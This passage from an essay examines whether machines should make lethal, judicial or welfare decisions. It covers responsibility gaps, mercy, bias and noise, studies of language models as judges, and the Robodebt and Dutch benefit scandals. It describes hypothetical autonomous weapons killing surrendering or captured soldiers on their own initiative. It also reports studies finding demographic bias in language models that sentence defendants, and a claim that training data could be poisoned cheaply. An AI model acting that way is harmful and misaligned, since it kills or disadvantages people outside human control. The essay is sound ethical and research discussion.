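That version of the argument is the strongest, although it covers fewer cases than campaigners want. A soldier killed by a shell fired from ten miles away had no one to appeal to even before AI. At the checkpoint, however, the man stands a few yards from the gun, where a guard could hear him, so replacing the guard with a machine takes away a hearing he would otherwise have had. The principle seems to be that people who can consider a particular person before using force against him ought to do so. It applies to checkpoints,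 prisons and most police work, but hardly to a gun that shoots down missiles.

Even at the checkpoint, the claim to a hearing is the man's, and he might gladly give it up for a much better chance of going home. This version therefore can't support Heyns's view that nothing could outweigh the objection. It supports a presumption against the weapons, which is fairly strong where the expected saving in lives is small or uncertain. Heyns's recommendation also didn't go as far as his principle. He asked states to adopt moratoria while they worked out an international framework, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to use the weapons.

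The argument is stronger in a courtroom than on a battlefield, because a defendant already has a right to be heard, while soldiers may lawfully shoot an enemy in combat without hearing him first. Heyns made the comparison himself, noting that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence and that we let machines make line calls in sport but not decide court cases.

### Compassion, forgiveness and hope

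In paragraphs 102 and 103 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo discusses compassion, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. A sentencing case shows why these might matter when software assesses people. A nineteen-year-old with three convictions has burgled a house. A program compares him with past offenders with similar records and rates him likely to reoffend.

A compassionate judge would also consider what prison would do to the defendant, and perhaps to his small daughter. Engineers could include some of this in the program, such as whether he has children. Forgiveness is more difficult, because a judge cannot forgive him on behalf of the householder he wronged. A court can, however, stop holding his past against him at some point, for example by disregarding old convictions. Software could follow such a rule more faithfully than a judge who has already read his file.

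Hope is the hardest for a program to supply. A good program would account for the fact that many young burglars stop as they get older. But it would still base its estimate on other people who resemble the defendant, while hope concerns what he himself might do. A judge could reasonably give him a chance even if most people like him had reoffended when given one.

A judge who acts on hope for a defendant would be taking a risk with someone else's home. Her hope is therefore a better reason to offer him training, supervision and a later review than to pretend that the risk is low. An accurate prediction can be compatible with that hope, but it would conflict if the court treated the prediction as a fact about what he is and closed off every chance to prove it wrong.

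### Whether mercy needs a merciful decider

Mercy here means treating someone less harshly than the rules would allow, out of concern for them. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy doubted that judges should show it. A creditor may forgive a debt because the money is his, but a judge acts for the public and has promised to do justice. Murphy thought that when a judge rightly gives a lighter sentence because of the offender's circumstances, she is being just rather than merciful.

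If he is correct, much of what people call mercy could be written into rules. Suppose the benefits claimant from earlier sections returns a form late because her mother was dying, and the penalty is the loss of a month's benefits. A kind official would waive the penalty, but a rule could also waive it for anyone whose close relative had died that month. Software could apply that rule to everyone, including claimants who were too exhausted or ashamed to ask, or who would have got a less kind official.

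The rule fails when nobody foresaw the claimant's reason for being late. If she was sitting with a neighbour's dying child, the software may find no close relative and charge the penalty. The office therefore needs someone with the authority to make an exception, and claimants need a way to reach that person. Whether a machine could fill this role depends on whether it can recognise what matters in a new case, which is unsettled. If it could, the claimant would get her money whether a person or a machine decided.

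Sometimes, though, people want more than the money or the shorter sentence. A pardoned offender knows that someone who was aware of what he had done, and could have refused, decided to spare him. A machine could grant the same leniency, but the pardon would not express anyone's decision, so the offender would not experience receiving mercy from someone. That experience matters most when a court is about to do something terrible to a person, and very little when an office cancels a parking fine.

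Heyns similarly feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum in war could not exceed it, as soldiers sometimes do through "grace and compassion". Engineers could set a higher minimum, but, as with the bathing soldier, they could not list every reason for sparing someone.

Putting a human in charge does not guarantee mercy either. North Carolina once made the death penalty mandatory for first-degree murder, and the US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). One objection in the lead opinion was that the law treated offenders as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". The fault was in the rule, which gave the human judges and juries who applied it no room to consider the individual. A court would have the same fault if a human judge signed whatever sentence a program produced.

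### When mercy becomes favouritism

The power to be lenient is also a power to discriminate, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). The Court considered a study of murder cases in Georgia. After the researchers adjusted for many other differences between the cases, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black. The Court still upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence by five votes to four.

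A judge can test whether she is favouring people like herself by asking if she would show the same mercy to a stranger who had the same reason but told his story badly. If she would spare a student because prison would end his studies, she should probably also spare an apprentice whose training it would end.

Mercy can pass this test and still need a judge, because the reason for it may become clear only after she has met the case. She notices something that no rule mentions, explains why it matters, and then owes the same treatment to everyone else in that position, or she is playing favourites. A rule could then state her reason and a machine could apply it. Software could also help check her mercy by finding the apprentices she had sent to prison, while leaving the exceptions to her.

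### What people think

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some comparisons, people rated proceedings before the AI judge as no less fair than those before a human.

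The gap had more to do with doubts about whether the machine would be accurate and thorough than with whether it would understand the parties or let them have their say. If dignity were the main concern, one would expect the reverse. The objection most people had in mind therefore seems to depend largely on how well the machines perform, and better machines might remove it.

Opinion about weapons is also less settled than campaigners suggest. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users in early 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys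 enemy units without human intervention.

That last system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The average was 4.31 in the United States and 4.87 in Spain. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.)

The same people agreed strongly that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. Average agreement on another seven-point scale was 6.13 in the United Kingdom, 6.05 in the United States and 6.09 in Spain. Many Spaniards must have come close to endorsing both the prohibition and a weapon that seems to break it. They may have thought a defensive system was different, or pictured the "enemy units" as vehicles.

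Jungherr and colleagues combined this question with two others to measure principled opposition to lethal autonomy. People's scores on this measure barely predicted their support for the six uses taken together, which depended much more on whether they thought AI was good for society. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, principled opponents rated the fully autonomous system lower, but belief in the benefits of AI was still about four times as strong a predictor.

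These results are a problem for Sparrow, whose argument depends on a widely shared convention that sending a robot to kill shows contempt. The survey found a widely shared principle, but people applied it loosely. However, it didn't ask whether they thought the weapons were disrespectful, so it can't refute him.

### Why opinion cannot settle the question

A government can use polls to learn whether people will accept a machine's verdicts, which matters because people are more willing to obey courts they think fair. But majority approval doesn't make a practice just, and large majorities have approved of plainly unjust ones. Public opinion has more authority where convention determines what counts as respect, as it partly does in the treatment of corpses. Even then, it matters whom researchers ask. The survey didn't include Ukraine or any other country where people were living through a war,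 and those people might have a different view of both the danger AI weapons pose and the protection they offer.

People can also be wrong about whether a court has given them what it owes them. If a hearing makes a machine judge seem fairer, a court could offer one even though nothing the defendant said could affect the decision. He might leave satisfied without having had a real hearing.

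## Who answers for a machine's decision

When an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, it may be unclear who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes a wrong and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for it.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known argument that this gap makes autonomous weapons wrong. He starts from the claim that in a just war someone must be able to answer for every death. An army that denies its enemies this much, he says, treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that an accident will occasionally leave nobody to blame, but he objects to a weapon that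 would typically do so.

### Programmer, commander, machine

Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a large region and attack enemy troops, and the drone keeps learning from its missions. It finds forty soldiers who have piled up their rifles and are sitting by the road under a white sheet, and it bombs them. On earlier flights it had learned that groups which stay still are easy to hit, and this came to outweigh the signs of surrender. Nobody intended this, and the tests showed no sign of it.

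In Sparrow's own, harsher example, a machine kills men it knows have surrendered. It does so for a reason of its own, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. A soldier who did the same would face trial, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they did their work properly and warned the army that the drone might sometimes attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk. The programmers also built the drone to learn, so the longer it flies, the less its behaviour reflects what they put into it. Sparrow compares them to parents, who do not answer for what their children do after leaving home.

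A commander who sends an autonomous drone could be held responsible for what it hits, just as we hold officers responsible when their shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for a weapon that is merely unreliable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they are supposed to be good at choosing targets. If the drone chooses the target, the commander would be answering for a choice she did not make and could not control.

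The machine itself could be held responsible only if it could be punished, and Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. Smashing a drone might satisfy a wish for revenge, but nobody supposes that the drone would suffer. The Gradient proposes a robot that adjusts in response to blame, but by that standard the robot would not have been punished. If a machine could suffer, we would owe it amends for punishing it by mistake and would have to mourn it when it died in battle, which would defeat the purpose of using it in place of soldiers.

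Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are likely to end up in the same position as child soldiers, who make too many of their own choices for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could still hold the commander responsible for the drone, but that would shift the unfairness from the men who died to her.

Sparrow himself said the argument did not apply to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were like other long-range weapons that can go astray. It applies to the drone only if the drone's behavior amounts to choosing and is not just hard to predict. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* says the argument is flawed and such weapons are not wrong in principle. Its author wrote on Practical Ethics that if a machine could bear moral responsibility, true artificial intelligence would have arrived, and that otherwise there are "no killer robots, just us".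 Child soldiers count against such a sharp division because they are neither tools nor fully responsible agents.

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) points out that child soldiers are a poor example for Sparrow's conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and made them kill, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for those killings. Simpson and Müller accept that real gaps in responsibility can occur. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible for his death. Unlike those parents, the commander armed the killer and sent it out, so the drone's choice of target cannot by itself clear her. Her better defence is that she took proper care and had no reason to expect what happened.

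### The commander who accepts a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) replies that the commander controls more than Sparrow allows. On his definition, she controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without that order. If she tells a reliable drone to bomb a certain building at noon, she controls whether the building gets bombed. If she tells it to patrol a region, she does not control whether a particular group of people dies, because in a slightly different situation the drone would have attacked someone else or nobody. But she does control whether a drone that might bomb someone is overhead, so she controls the risk and can be responsible for imposing it.

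Himmelreich compares her with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, yet he is plainly responsible. Because he has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to an injured climber. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but she must explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, and distinguishes it from being blameworthy.

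This is a good reply to the claim that the commander had no relevant control. It does not establish that she is to blame, since blame also depends on what she knew, and Himmelreich sets out to defend only the control condition. The rescue leader knew that climbers and rangers fall, whereas the commander knew that her drone might make mistakes but not that it had become more likely to target people who were sitting still. The reply also leaves the relatives with little explanation, because the commander can tell them why she sent a drone to the region but would say the same to the family of everyone it killed that month.

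### An acceptable rate of failure

Simpson and Müller deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. When a bridge collapses, the engineer is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if she took a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons. But if the cause was a once-in-300-years flood, there may be no one to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such floods would use money that could do more good elsewhere. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a product must be.

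Regulators can judge whether a medicine is safe enough only from large numbers of patients. Suppose they allow an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, that doesn't show that anyone did wrong, though the company may still owe him compensation. Simpson and Müller argue that, in the same way, it might be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and that no one would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths.

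Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as engineers can make it. The obvious objection is that an army which replaces its soldiers with robots protects its own people by endangering foreigners. To answer it, they compare ways of protecting 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die.

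| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and halve it for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first but sacrifices the unlucky million. Using robots that met the first condition would resemble the third policy, which protects some people better than others but makes everyone safer. The enemy's civilians would seem to have little to object to if the only alternative were a more dangerous human army.

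The comparison with bridges and drugs is weaker for a drone that keeps learning, because a drug's ingredients stay the same after its trial. The drone that bombed the forty soldiers had changed somewhat since the army tested it. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the last version, and that some systems may be able to rewrite their own programs during a mission. An army could avoid these changes by banning any learning after testing. That would make the failure rate easier to measure, although the enemy would still create situations that the tests left out.

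Who sets the rate also matters. Voters who drive over a dangerous bridge can vote out the government that approved it, but the people under a drone have no vote in the country that licensed it. Simpson and Müller, whose slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", recognise part of this problem. They want governments to test and license such weapons, and international organisations to hold badly run states to account.

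In 2023 the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued that there are no responsibility gaps at all. They say some harms are blameless, and blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real problem is a control gap, where the machine does not keep its risks to a morally acceptable level. On this view, finding a culprit is less urgent than asking whether the drone can recognise a surrender well enough to be used. That is sensible advice for preventing the next attack. But somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the relatives get no answer if the drone met that standard and killed the forty men anyway.

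### Blame, punishment, payment and explanation

People disagree partly because they use "responsible" to mean different things. Sparrow argues that a machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it, but he also says that relatives should learn who was responsible and why. People can often explain a death even when no one deserves punishment for it.

Moral blame requires that somebody was at fault. Programmers who skipped a test or a commander who ignored a warning are to blame, but if everyone took proper care, nobody is. Nobody is to blame when a careful pilot makes an honest mistake either, so a machine creates a new responsibility gap only when it does something that would have been wrong if a person had done it. Himmelreich includes this condition in his definition of a responsibility gap, but he notes that the definition also covers harm done by animals, and he doubts that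 such gaps are always a moral problem.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent, or at least recklessness, and the commander had neither. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but that rule requires a subordinate's crime, and a drone cannot commit one. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* notes that the law has long had doctrines for people who direct others to do wrong. These would cover an officer who used the drone to kill prisoners, or who sent it out again knowing that it had bombed prisoners the week before, but not a careful officer the first time it happened. Forty prisoners could therefore be dead with no one to convict, whereas a soldier who had knowingly shot them could go to prison.

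A state can owe compensation even if no individual is found guilty. Since 1907 the law of war has required a state that breaks its rules to pay compensation where the case demands it, and has made the state responsible for everything its soldiers do. A government might argue that an unforeseeable malfunction broke no rule. A law could rule out that argument by making the state pay whenever its weapon kills someone who should have been spared, as some laws already make companies pay for harm from their products without proof of fault. The harder problem is that foreign families can rarely make a state pay, which was true long before autonomous weapons existed.

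Someone can always be given the duty to explain an attack, because somebody decided to use the weapon. But that person may be unable to explain it. If the weapon's workings are opaque, she cannot say why it attacked, and if it has changed its own program since, there may be no way to find out. Good records would help.

Sometimes nobody answers for a human decision either. In August 2021 an American drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after mistaking an aid worker for a bomber. The Pentagon admitted the mistake and offered the family money, but it punished nobody. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons because nobody would go to prison for the weapons' errors has to either condemn the lack of punishment in this case or explain why it was acceptable.

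### Naming an officer in advance

A legislature could try to close the responsibility gap by making one officer responsible for each weapon. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. But they argue that a person of high enough standing could accept that responsibility, which they call writing a "blank check".

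Accepting responsibility can give a person duties to explain, apologise, compensate or resign, but it cannot make her guilty. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falklands, although an official inquiry later decided that the government was not to blame for the invasion. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence, a court that agreed would be punishing an innocent woman.

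Whether the named officer is a scapegoat depends on what the law holds her responsible for and what powers it gives her. If she sees the test results, can restrict where the drone flies and can refuse to send it, it is fair to blame her for using those powers badly. If she only signs a form because the rules require a name, she is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. Choosing a junior officer would make this worse, because it would protect the generals and manufacturers who had more influence over the weapon.

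Most of the objection is therefore contingent on how states regulate these weapons. States can require records, pay families without proof of fault, give a senior officer both the duty and the means to control a weapon, and limit weapons to tasks where surprises are rare. Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, but the same is true of some bridge collapses and of the strike in Kabul. No such law would answer the complaint that relatives are entitled to somebody's reason for killing these particular men, because nobody had one, and naming an officer afterwards does not supply it. That complaint is intrinsic, but it repeats the right-reasons argument and would count just as much against shelling a distant trench.

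In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo requires a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, not just a named person. This resembles the tracing condition in theories of meaningful human control. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible after a death, whereas Leo wants the duties settled beforehand, which makes it easier to show later that someone neglected them. A long chain may still leave no one seriously at fault, because each of fifty people may have made only a small, forgivable error. But if "verify" means that an outsider can check whether an officer had the knowledge and authority to control a drone, the requirement would rule out using an officer who lacked either as a scapegoat.

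A general who agreed in advance to answer for whatever a drone did, and had real powers to back that promise, might well satisfy Leo's demand for a chain of responsibility. She would still break the rule in paragraph 198 if she let the drone decide whom to kill, because Leo distinguishes answering for a decision from making it.

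## Consistency in courts and public offices

The main moral argument for using machines is that they would judge more consistently than people do. Pope Leo mentions and rejects this argument in paragraph 198. It is strongest in courts and benefits offices, where hundreds of officials decide thousands of similar cases.

Suppose two men with the same record burgle neighbouring houses. One judge sentences the first man to three years in prison, and another in the same courthouse sentences the second to nine. The second man has a complaint whatever the right sentence is, because nothing about him or his crime explains the extra six years. In 1940 Robert Jackson, the US attorney general, told Congress that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on which judge heard the case. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz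 and Schrag, quotes him.

The principle behind the complaint is that courts should treat like cases alike. It makes favouritism harder and helps people foresee how the law will affect them. But it doesn't determine what sentence either man should get. If five years was the right sentence, giving both men nine would satisfy the principle but help neither of them.

### Bias, noise and the size of an error

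People usually call a judge biased if she is prejudiced. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word more broadly in *Noise* (2021). For them, bias is average error in one direction, whatever causes it, and noise is unwanted variation between judgements of like cases. A standard formula in statistics combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If five years is right for this burglary, the first judge was two years too lenient and the second four years too harsh. Their errors of −2 and +4 average +1, so their bias is one year. Their sentences average six years and each is three years from that average, so their noise (a standard deviation) is three years. The squared errors, 4 and 16, average 10, and the formula gives the same answer, 1² + 3² = 10.

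Now add two machines that never vary. One gives every such burglar seven years, and the other gives every such burglar nine.

| Who decides | Bias (years) | Noise (years) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two judges | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| The seven-year machine | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The nine-year machine | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The machine that gives everyone seven years does better than the judges, although its bias is twice theirs. The nine-year machine is just as consistent but does worse than the judges, because it gives everyone the sentence that only the harsher judge would have given.

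Kahneman and his co-authors think that organisations worry a great deal about bias but hardly notice noise, the variation between judgments of the same case. They are right that reducing noise always reduces error if the bias stays the same. But a court that replaced its judges with software would get a new bias along with the lower noise. That bias would be much harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing the right sentence, and few people would claim to know the exact prison term an offender should get. Anyone can measure noise by giving several judges the same file, so most of the evidence in favour of machines is about noise rather than bias.

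The formula also treats two years too many in prison as no worse than two years too few, a moral assumption that criminal lawyers have traditionally rejected. An average can also hide discrimination. If a machine added two years for defendants from one ethnic group and took two years off for an equal number from another, its average error would be zero, and it would still give the same answer every time it received the same file. The discrimination would show up only if someone calculated the bias for each group separately.

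### How much human decisions vary

In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published a study in which 50 federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same 20 case files and proposed sentences. In an extortion case, one judge proposed 20 years in prison and a fine of $65,000, while another proposed three years and no fine. A larger study in 1981 gave 16 invented cases to 208 federal judges. In 13 of those cases, the judges did not all agree on whether to send the offender to prison.

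Kahneman and his co-authors used the 1981 study to measure the noise. The average prison sentence was seven years, and the noise was 3.4 years. Two judges picked at random would have given the same offender sentences that differed by 3.8 years on average.

Part of this noise arose because some judges were harsher overall than others, and part because judges disagreed about which offenders deserved harshness. Each part came to about 2.4 years. Their squares add, as those of bias and noise do, so the total is about 3.4 years (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²). The first part is hard to defend. The second may include some careful moral thinking, for instance by a judge who has concluded that swindling pensioners is worse than her colleagues think. But an offender cannot choose a judge who shares his view of his crime, so his sentence still depends on which judge he happens to get.

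These judges were reading files, with no defendant present and nobody's freedom at stake. *Refugee Roulette* used real decisions, including 133,000 by asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum in 3% of cases and another in 75%. Cities also differed widely: a Chinese applicant had a 76% chance of success in Orlando and a 7% chance in Atlanta, according to ABA Journal's *Study*.

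The applicants in Orlando may have had better cases than those in Atlanta, but the merits of cases are much less likely to explain differences between judges in a single court that assigns cases at random. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a later analysis by a research centre that studies US government records, compares random assignment to a drug trial. If each judge hears enough cases, all of them get an equivalent mix, so differences in their grant rates must come from something else, such as the judges' own predispositions. *Refugee Roulette* found that an applicant's chances depended strongly on whether she had a lawyer and on the judge's sex and previous work. ABA Journal reports that female judges granted asylum at a 44% higher rate than male judges, perhaps because more of the women had worked for groups that defended immigrants or the poor.

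We can't tell from these figures whether the judge who granted 3% or the one who granted 75% was closer to the truth. Software that copied the court's average would remove the differences between judges but might still send many genuine refugees back to persecution. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors recommended better training and more independent appeals, which might improve accuracy as well as consistency. They did not propose forcing judges towards a common grant rate.

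### Bail and the outcomes nobody saw

Bail is one of the few areas where researchers can partly check who is right, because a judge who releases a defendant before trial makes a prediction that can be tested against later events. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past arrests in New York City and compared its predictions with judges' decisions.

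Court data can't show whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have fled if she had released him. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records is risky, because the judge may have jailed him for something the file doesn't mention, such as shouting threats in the courtroom.

Their solution relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on courts assigning cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 returned to court. They can let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of them to jail, then count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. If that number is lower than the number who failed to return among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The researchers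 don't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released.

This method can test only a policy of jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To simulate a policy for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, and they checked how much errors in those estimates would change the results. In one simulation, a policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court. The policy could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

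The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges, using only what was in the file. It predicted better than the judges did. Whatever made the judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, seems to have made their predictions worse on average. This is strong evidence that much of the variation in judges' bail decisions is noise rather than insight.

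This was a simulation, and no judge used the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that a prediction isn't a decision. Somebody still has to decide how likely a defendant must be to flee before a court may jail him without a conviction. The economist Albright studied bail in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when judges already had risk predictions and the state added recommendations based on them. The recommendations had their own effect on judges' decisions, so whoever set the risk level at which the software recommended release had power over defendants.

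Even an accurate and consistent tool can treat two groups unequally. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its makers replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low-risk. The tool labels 60 out of 100 people high-risk in the first group and 20 out of 100 in the second. In the first group, 24 of the 56 people who never reoffend (43%) are labelled high-risk, compared with 8 of 72 (11%) in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't provide both kinds of equality, so a legislature has to decide which matters more.

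### Language models as judges

Most legal cases require more than a prediction. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The portrayal influenced the judges, but GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to the portrayal, much as law students had. Changing the wording of its instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

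University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports another experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

A supporter of machine judges could reasonably say that GPT-4o was the better judge in both experiments, since a war criminal should not win an appeal for being likeable. Posner doubts this. He says law students are formalists too, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. He also argues that models learn from published opinions, in which judges give the official reasons for their decisions and leave out much of what influenced them. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary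 of their paper, he and Saran conclude that courts should use AI to support human judgement instead of trying to replicate it.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People told to follow the law still gave some weight to justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models' answers varied far less than people's, and asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them only somewhat less rigid. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes related work on contracts, in which people sometimes agreed to share a loss when the other side was in real hardship, while GPT-4o almost never did.

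*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used human judges as the standard because sentencing has no official right answer. The researchers asked 123 retired judges to pass sentence in two fictional cases involving rape and violence, and gave the same cases to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers infer from this that the models would be closer to "any plausible ground truth".

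That doesn't follow. Suppose the judges' sentences average six years with a standard deviation of three, and a model always gives eight. Measured from the judges' average, the mean squared error is 4 for the model and 9 for the judges. But if the right sentence is four years, the error is 4² = 16 for the model and 2² + 3² = 13 for the judges. The model is better only if the judges' average isn't too far wrong in the same direction as the model, and the experiment couldn't test that.

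A model may consistently give the same answer to the same file but change its answer when someone alters a detail that should be irrelevant. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for this problem. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one such detail at a time (for example, the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial) and asked the models for a sentence. They found pervasive inconsistency and bias, with the strongest biases on demographic details.

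Models that matched real judges' sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, possibly because a model gets better at predicting judges partly by learning their prejudices. Hu and colleagues also found that a model's release date made no significant difference to its bias, so newer models aren't necessarily fairer, although their results don't cover the models of 2026.

Jury experiments had similarly mixed results. Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury study with three models in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that in sexual assault cases the models varied less than human jurors and needed more persuading to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

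ChatGPT's answers also changed with the phrasing when the law professor Jonathan Choi asked it five legal questions, each rephrased 2,000 times. A court could remove that variation by requiring everyone to use the same wording, but this wouldn't show that it had picked the right wording. If every court relied on the same model, they would also share its mistakes. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in the data used to train language models for as little as $60.

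### The Dutch and Australian benefit scandals

Repeated mistakes by two governments have already caused harm. From 2016 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. A computer took each person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the system used the average to calculate a debt.

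Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her total earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight that she was on benefits. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but people who need benefits for part of a year usually don't have it. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

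Robodebt required only simple division, not artificial intelligence. The computer matched the records, averaged the income and produced the demands. People chose to treat an average as proof, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this would require a change in the law. People also decided that staff would no longer check each discrepancy first and that claimants would have to disprove the debt.

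For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros per family. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

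People's later decisions caused much of the harm. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped payments to all the parents who used it. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the fees had to repay the entire year's allowance, even if they were only a few hundred euros short. That rule was the tax authority's interpretation of the law, and judges on the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

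The Dutch model influenced whom officials investigated, but people decided what happened to the parents they caught. Removing nationality from the model would have ended one injustice by making the selection of families fairer, but the repayment rule would still have ruined families.

If different officials had judged these cases individually, some of them would have noticed the mistake. But a uniform error is easier to correct once someone has proved it. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that one woman's debt was unlawful, and the same flaw invalidated every other debt that relied on averaging alone. By contrast, when a harsh asylum judge wrongly refuses applicants, each of them has to win a separate appeal.

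### Individual justice and discretion

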